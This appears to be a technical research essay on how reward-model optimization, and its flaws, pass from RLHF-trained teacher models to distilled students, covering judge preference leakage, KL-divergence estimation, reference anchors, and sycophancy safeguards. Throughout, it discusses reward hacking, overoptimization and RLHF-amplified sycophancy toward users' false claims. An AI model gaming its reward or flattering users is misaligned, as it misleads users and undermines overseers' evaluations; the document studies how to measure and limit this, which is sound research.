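Gold rewards on the four example prompts were skewed to the left, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, which may hint at earlier optimization. A model already optimized close to the highest possible reward would produce many good answers and a tail of poor ones, but so would any competent model that sometimes fails.

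### Judges that favour their own students

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, and these judges, like reward models, may share the teacher's errors. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students trained on data that it or a related model generated.

They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both writers and judges. Each model wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the judges compare the resulting students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For the students, they used the pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B to avoid traces of earlier distillation.

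For two students i and j, where w_ii is student i's win rate under the judge that wrote its training answers and m_i is its average win rate under the two judges, the leakage score is

½ · [ (w_ii − m_i)/m_i + (w_jj − m_j)/m_j ]

For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If both students average 50%, each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the judge. Qwen students scored 27.9% with the same pair of judges. With Llama and Gemini as judges, the scores were 16.4% for Mistral students and 21.9% for Qwen students.

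Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and student, using Mistral with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| How the judge is related to the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote them, using the same prompts as before | 19.3% |
| The judge's student wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
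| A more distant relative of the judge wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only ranked pairs of answers for DPO | 5.2% |

A second generation of imitation preserved most of the effect. When one Mistral model learned from a judge's answers and a second Mistral model learned only from the first model's answers, the score was still 82–94% of the original. A developer who avoids using the student's teacher as a judge may therefore still choose the model that trained that teacher.

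The DPO result is directly relevant to pipelines like Zephyr's, where only the ranking stage adds to the recorded KL. Learning from a judge's written answers produced more than four times as much leakage as learning from its rankings. The comparison covers one student model and one pair of judges, and the DPO student had first trained on human-written answers, so the ratio could be quite different in other setups.

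The judges favored their own students without recognizing their answers. When asked to identify those answers, they did about as well as guessing, whereas a small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. Much of the effect appears to come from style and format. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing format lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

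Leakage scores don't capture errors that two judges share, which are the ones that matter most for compounding. If GPT-4o and Llama both overrate long answers to the same degree, the bias cancels out of the score. The scores for that pair were close to zero, at −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. This could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that both judges reward the same traits in both students.

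A positive score doesn't prove that the judge is wrong, since two judges may have different but reasonable standards. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test that compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels. The pairs of answers it judged included some from models they count as GPT-4's students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected it, so some of what a related judge rewards is a mistake by human standards.

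An inherited flaw can survive evaluation in this way. If a teacher's reward overvalues a confident tone, the student copies the tone, and a judge trained with a similar reward scores it highly. The proxy–gold gap will look small if the same judge supplies the gold score. But preference leakage is only indirect evidence of inherited reward pressure, because a model might favour familiar text without any reward training. Li and colleagues did not compare answers from before and after a teacher's RLHF.

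### When the inheritance is an improvement

If a teacher's reward training did more good than harm, the student inherits mostly real improvement. Under the best-of-n law from Gao and colleagues, with the illustrative constants used earlier, a teacher that stops before the peak, at d = 3 (9 nats), has the same gold reward of 2.1 as one that stops well past it, at d = 7 (49 nats). Perfect students of the two would be equally good. If each student then trains on an aligned reward for 1 recorded nat, the first student's gold reward rises to 2.4 and the second's falls to 1.6.

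Commercial developers want users to like the product, so they have good reason to stop training before the peak, but they can only find the peak on the measure they use. When Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to stop favouring evasive answers, the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored worse on harmlessness late in training. Crowdworkers following the old instructions would probably have rated the same change as an improvement.

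A good starting point also makes the second stage easier. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned their model first partly to reduce the exploration and training time that reinforcement learning needed. If they had started from the pretrained model, it would have had to learn from the second reward, by trial and error, what the student had already copied.

A better second reward can also repair inherited flaws. In the runs that Wolf and colleagues restarted from the SFT model, new comparisons narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward over four rounds, though some overoptimization remained.

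The new reward has to penalize an inherited error to remove it. It isn't enough for the two rewards' errors to be independent. In the example at the start of this section, the student's reward neither favored nor penalized the teacher's error, so the error remained. A reward that tracks quality will penalize a habit that makes answers worse, as padding does, but may not penalize a harmless mannerism.

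A tight KL limit restricts this correction. Suppose the teacher raised an error by 2.8 standard deviations, as in that example, and the student's reward has a correlation of −0.5 with the error. A limit of 2 nats allows a tilt of 2, which lowers the error by only 1 standard deviation. Removing all of it takes a tilt of about 5.7 and a recorded KL of 16 nats, twice the teacher's divergence from the base model. Anthropic reduced the correction needed by having the teacher revise its harmful answers before the student trained on them.

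## Ways to count or limit the inherited share, and what they cost

A developer can act on inherited reward optimization without knowing how large it is. Measuring a second KL divergence takes little effort, much less than replacing the reference model or the stopping rule.

### Reporting KL from the base model

The measurement needs the final model p, the distilled reference p_ref and the student's own base model p₀. The final model writes M answers to a fixed set of prompts, and all three models score each answer. The average log ratio to the base model estimates the total KL:

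total KL ≈ (1/M) · Σ log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

Replacing p₀ with p_ref gives the recorded KL, and subtracting it from the total estimates the unrecorded term. In the earlier example with identical normal rewards, the log ratio to the base model has a mean of 18 nats and a standard deviation of 6. A hundred answers give the total to within about 0.6 nats, which is more than enough to distinguish 18 from the recorded 2.

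The choice of estimator matters more for the total than for the recorded KL. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) compared several estimators on a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The plain average of the log ratios is unbiased but can be negative in a small sample. Many training libraries avoid this by adding p₀/p − 1 to each log ratio, a term that averages zero in theory. In the experiment, this version gave 6.28 nats, compared with 6.76 for the plain average. With one answer per prompt, its standard deviation was 2.54, compared with 0.16 for the plain average.

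The added term becomes enormous on answers to which the earlier model assigns high probability but which the later one rarely writes, and this problem grows as the models diverge. In the normal example, applied to whole answers, its standard deviation is about 7 when the KL divergence is 2 nats and about 66 million when it is 18. A better method sums the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled answer. The result is never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is at most that of the plain average. In their test, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

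Even a precise total is only a warning sign, because it includes everything the student has learned since pretraining. A single formatting token can dominate it. If the base model gives the marker that ends a chat answer a probability of one in a million, that marker alone adds 13.8 nats to every answer. A developer can exclude the marker, but the total will still include changes in knowledge and style. A high total is therefore a reason to run the more specific comparisons described earlier, such as one with a control student. Rare exploits add very few nats, so they can be present even when the total is low, though a low total is some evidence against broad habits.

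Anyone who reports the figure should also name the reference checkpoint. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) uses "the initial base model" as the reference in all its experiments, but its starting models include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which are both finished chat models. "KL from the base model" can therefore mean the recorded KL.

### Recording who wrote and filtered the answers

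A record of the training data can help show where a shift came from, which KL from the base model does not. For each dataset, the record should list the teacher and its version, the sampling temperature, every filter or judge, and the share of answers each filter kept. That share gives the size of the filter's own shift in nats.

Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) gives much of this information for the Think models. In the SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B wrote most of the mathematics and code. DeepSeek R1 wrote the ordinary chat, safety, multilingual and table answers, which make up about one example in eight. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases used to filter answers to some of the Python problems. For preference training, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. A researcher looking for habits from human-preference training would start with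 R1's share, because it contains most of the open-ended conversation.

Such a record shows possible sources of inheritance but not how much was inherited. It also ends at the immediate teacher unless that teacher has its own record. This is a serious gap, because in the preference leakage tests a judge's favouritism survived a second generation of imitation almost intact.

The seller of a closed teacher generally withholds the base model, the reward model and the full token probabilities, so the developer cannot calculate the reward gain or the checkpoint ratio. The developer can still compare the student with a control, using an outside measure of quality.

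A laboratory that distills students from its own teachers has none of these problems. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek trained specialist models for domains such as mathematics, programming and search, all from the same base checkpoint, using large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists generated training data for the final model, which then went through reinforcement learning again. Models trained on this data scored only marginally below the specialists, and the later reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek had every model it would need to split the final model's total KL by stage, which would take little more than storage and some scoring.

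### Changing the anchor

A developer could start training from the distilled student but penalize divergence from its base model instead of from the student itself. The ideal result is then p₀ · exp(r_S/β)/Z, where r_S is the student's own reward, and it no longer includes the teacher's tilt.

Bringing the student within a KL budget measured from the base model removes the inherited optimization, but it also removes everything else the teacher taught, except what the new reward restores. In the example with normal distributions, a student that has copied its teacher starts 8 nats from the base model, four times a budget of 2 nats, before counting any change in format. The version of Zephyr that skipped supervised fine-tuning performed poorly, which suggests that this approach can reduce quality, although there the base model was the starting point as well as the reference.

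Two penalties at once give a compromise. With a weight of β₁ on divergence from the distilled student and β₂ on divergence from the base model, the ideal result is

p ∝ p_ref^w · p₀^(1−w) · exp( r_S / (β₁ + β₂) ), where w = β₁ / (β₁ + β₂)

Equal weights halve the teacher's tilt. They also halve the shift toward answering questions properly, because the formula cannot distinguish the two.

An anchor fine-tuned only on human-written answers keeps the format without the teacher's tilt, but writing the answers takes a lot of time. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about two working years to write a set the size of InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts, and about 380 for one the size of Olmo 3's 2.3 million examples. Many of Olmo 3's entries are also long reasoning traces that few people could write well. A realistic human-written set will therefore be small and cover fewer topics. That weakens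 the anchor, because training heavily penalizes a good kind of answer if the reference never learned it.

### Reward training first, distillation afterwards

Distilled models can have the same weakness. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that distillation prunes rare behaviours and that a penalty anchored to the distilled model then keeps them from coming back. Training seldom samples an answer that the distilled model almost never gives, and the penalty on that answer is large when it appears. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% adds 1.6 nats to the penalty, while raising it from one in a million to 50% adds 6.2.

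They similarly argue against DPO that its gradient vanishes for such answers, but this is true only when the penalty β is strong. DPO starts with the model equal to the reference, so every pair starts with a weight of one half in the gradient. Suppose the preferred answer starts out a million times less likely than the rejected one. By the time the model rates the two equally likely, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.2 with β = 0.1 and to about one in a million with β = 1.

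The first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution had eight clusters, a six-cluster model represented the original, and a model with three or four clusters represented its distilled student. The reward favoured a single cluster. Across 20 runs per setting, training the larger model on the reward and then distilling it gave higher and more consistent rewards than distilling first, with DPO and with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Longer training did not fix this for the models distilled first.

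The second experiment used SmolLM2 language models. A 360-million-parameter model learned from samples of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and a 135-million-parameter model learned from the 360-million-parameter model. The reward was an answer's likelihood under another small model trained on the 360-million-parameter model's low-temperature samples. Reward training before distillation again gave higher rewards than distilling first, averaged over three runs. With DPO, though, the model distilled first covered the original distribution slightly better.

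Two problems weaken the evidence from the language experiment. The two pipelines applied reward training to models of different sizes, so capacity could explain some of the difference between them. The reward also favoured common behaviour, because low-temperature samples are a model's most typical text, while the argument is about rare behaviour. Neither experiment used a teacher trained with RLHF before distillation, so both demonstrate lost coverage rather than inherited reward optimization.

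Cha and Cho's remedy of aligning the large model first and distilling it afterwards would also make inherited reward optimization harder to count. The final student would have no KL record because it was trained only by imitation, so all its reward optimization would be inherited. The developer can publish the teacher's KL alongside the student, but that number describes a different model, and low-temperature sampling during distillation may have strengthened the tilt toward high-reward outputs.

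### Safeguards tied to the reference

Some safeguards limit one particular fault instead of the overall divergence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive one for agreement with a user's false claim. Starting from the ideal RLHF solution, they look for the closest policy, in KL divergence, that agrees with the claim no more often than the reference does. This turns out to be ordinary RLHF with a penalty λ subtracted from the reward of every agreeing answer:

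λ = max{ 0, β · log( m₁ / m₀ ) }

Here β is again the reward deducted per nat of KL divergence from the reference, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. When m₁ exceeds m₀, RLHF alone would increase agreement, and the penalty returns it exactly to the reference's rate. Otherwise the penalty is zero and agreement can fall.

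The guarantee is only as good as that rate. Suppose a teacher's RLHF raised its agreement with some false claim from 20% to 50%, and a student copied the 50% rate. The safeguard would cap the student at 50%, and the student's developer could truthfully report that the student's reward training had not increased sycophancy. Because the paper calls the reference the "base model", a reader might even conclude that the student was no more sycophantic than after pretraining.

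Without the safeguard, the inherited rate of agreement also makes the student more responsive to a biased reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, for weak optimization, the change in agreement is proportional to a(1 − a) times the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers, where a is the reference's rate of agreement. This factor is 0.16 when a is 20% and 0.25 when a is 50%, so the same reward gap changes agreement about 1.6 times as much in the distilled student.

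The same derivation works with a ceiling taken from outside the pipeline. To limit the student to 20% agreement, the developer adds β · log 4 to β · log(m₁/m₀), because the odds of agreement have to fall from even to 1:4. That correction needs as little as 0.19 nats of recorded KL. But the developer has to know that 20% is the right target, and can't learn that from the reference.

Their measurements suggest that biased rewards are common. For each prompt containing a false claim, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with the claim and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. They did not test the penalty in training. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model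 trained against an imperfect detector could learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Stopping by an independent evaluation

An outside measure of quality, or gold reward, can set such a ceiling and can also replace KL as the stopping rule. The developer scores the distilled reference and a series of later checkpoints on gold reward and keeps the best one, without having to estimate how much optimization the student inherited. But if gold reward falls from the first checkpoint onward, stopping early cannot help, and the developer needs different training answers.

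Evaluators can only penalize faults they recognize. Judges also tend to favor students trained on data from related models, a bias called preference leakage, so the judge should not be the student's teacher, a model related to the teacher, or the source of the reward. Tests with checkable answers are safer but cover only part of what a chat model does, and very rare flaws will escape any evaluation of practical size.

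Human comparisons are the main expense. A developer needs about 2,200 of them for an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one checkpoint to another 53% of the time instead of 50%, or about 22,000 for ten such tests. KL is still useful for spacing the checkpoints. The developer also needs to re-evaluate the top-scoring checkpoint on new prompts, because the best of ten noisy scores is probably too high.

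### When training has no KL penalty

Many recent pipelines have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe that several later projects follow, removed it because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo also left it out, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) omits the penalty "following recent practice". *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the trained model and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of its two processors.

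The practice is not universal, even for reasoning. Training collapsed without the penalty in *Ring-Zero* (2026) and in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), where a weight of 0.0001 prevented the collapse. *APO* (2025) reports that removing the penalty sped up learning on reasoning tasks but lowered scores on general benchmarks. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from a standard method raised average accuracy only from 53.4% to 54.0%. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) found a similarly small effect on scores but keeps the penalty for stability. DeepSeek varied the penalty's strength by domain for *DeepSeek-V3.2* and found that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

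The move away from the KL penalty is clearest where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* replaced the reward model with a rule that checks correctness, citing reward hacking. For rewards learned from human preferences, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty as typical. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* adds that arguments for removing the penalty often apply to base models that have had no fine-tuning. But according to the survey, Skywork-OR1 dropped the KL penalty for a distilled student of R1 after finding that the penalty held the model so close to its reference that mathematics scores levelled off.

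Removing the penalty does not remove what the student inherited. A reward for correct answers scores a flattering solution the same as a plain one, so it provides no direct pressure against an inherited tone. Without the penalty, there is also one less limit on further drift, so measuring the drift is more useful. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 without a KL term and still plotted its divergence from the reference, which grew during training. The memory problem in *Aryabhata 2* need not prevent this measurement, because a developer can save a few thousand answers and score them afterwards, loading one model at a time.

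A penalty in the code also does not guarantee that the model stays close to its reference. Shah and colleagues show that putting the plain log ratio directly into the training loss produces a gradient that is zero on average, so it adds noise without constraining the model. Other projects penalize divergence from a reference that changes during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the current model, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model's weights. As with NVIDIA's resets, measuring the total divergence requires a separate comparison with a fixed checkpoint.

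That measurement is more informative when taken in both directions. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty sharply reduced the usual KL, which averages over the trained model's answers, but had much less effect on the KL that averages over the reference's answers. Suppose training nearly eliminates half of the reference's answers and keeps the rest in proportion. The usual KL never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the other grows without limit as the lost half becomes rarer. A developer who logs only the usual KL could miss this loss.
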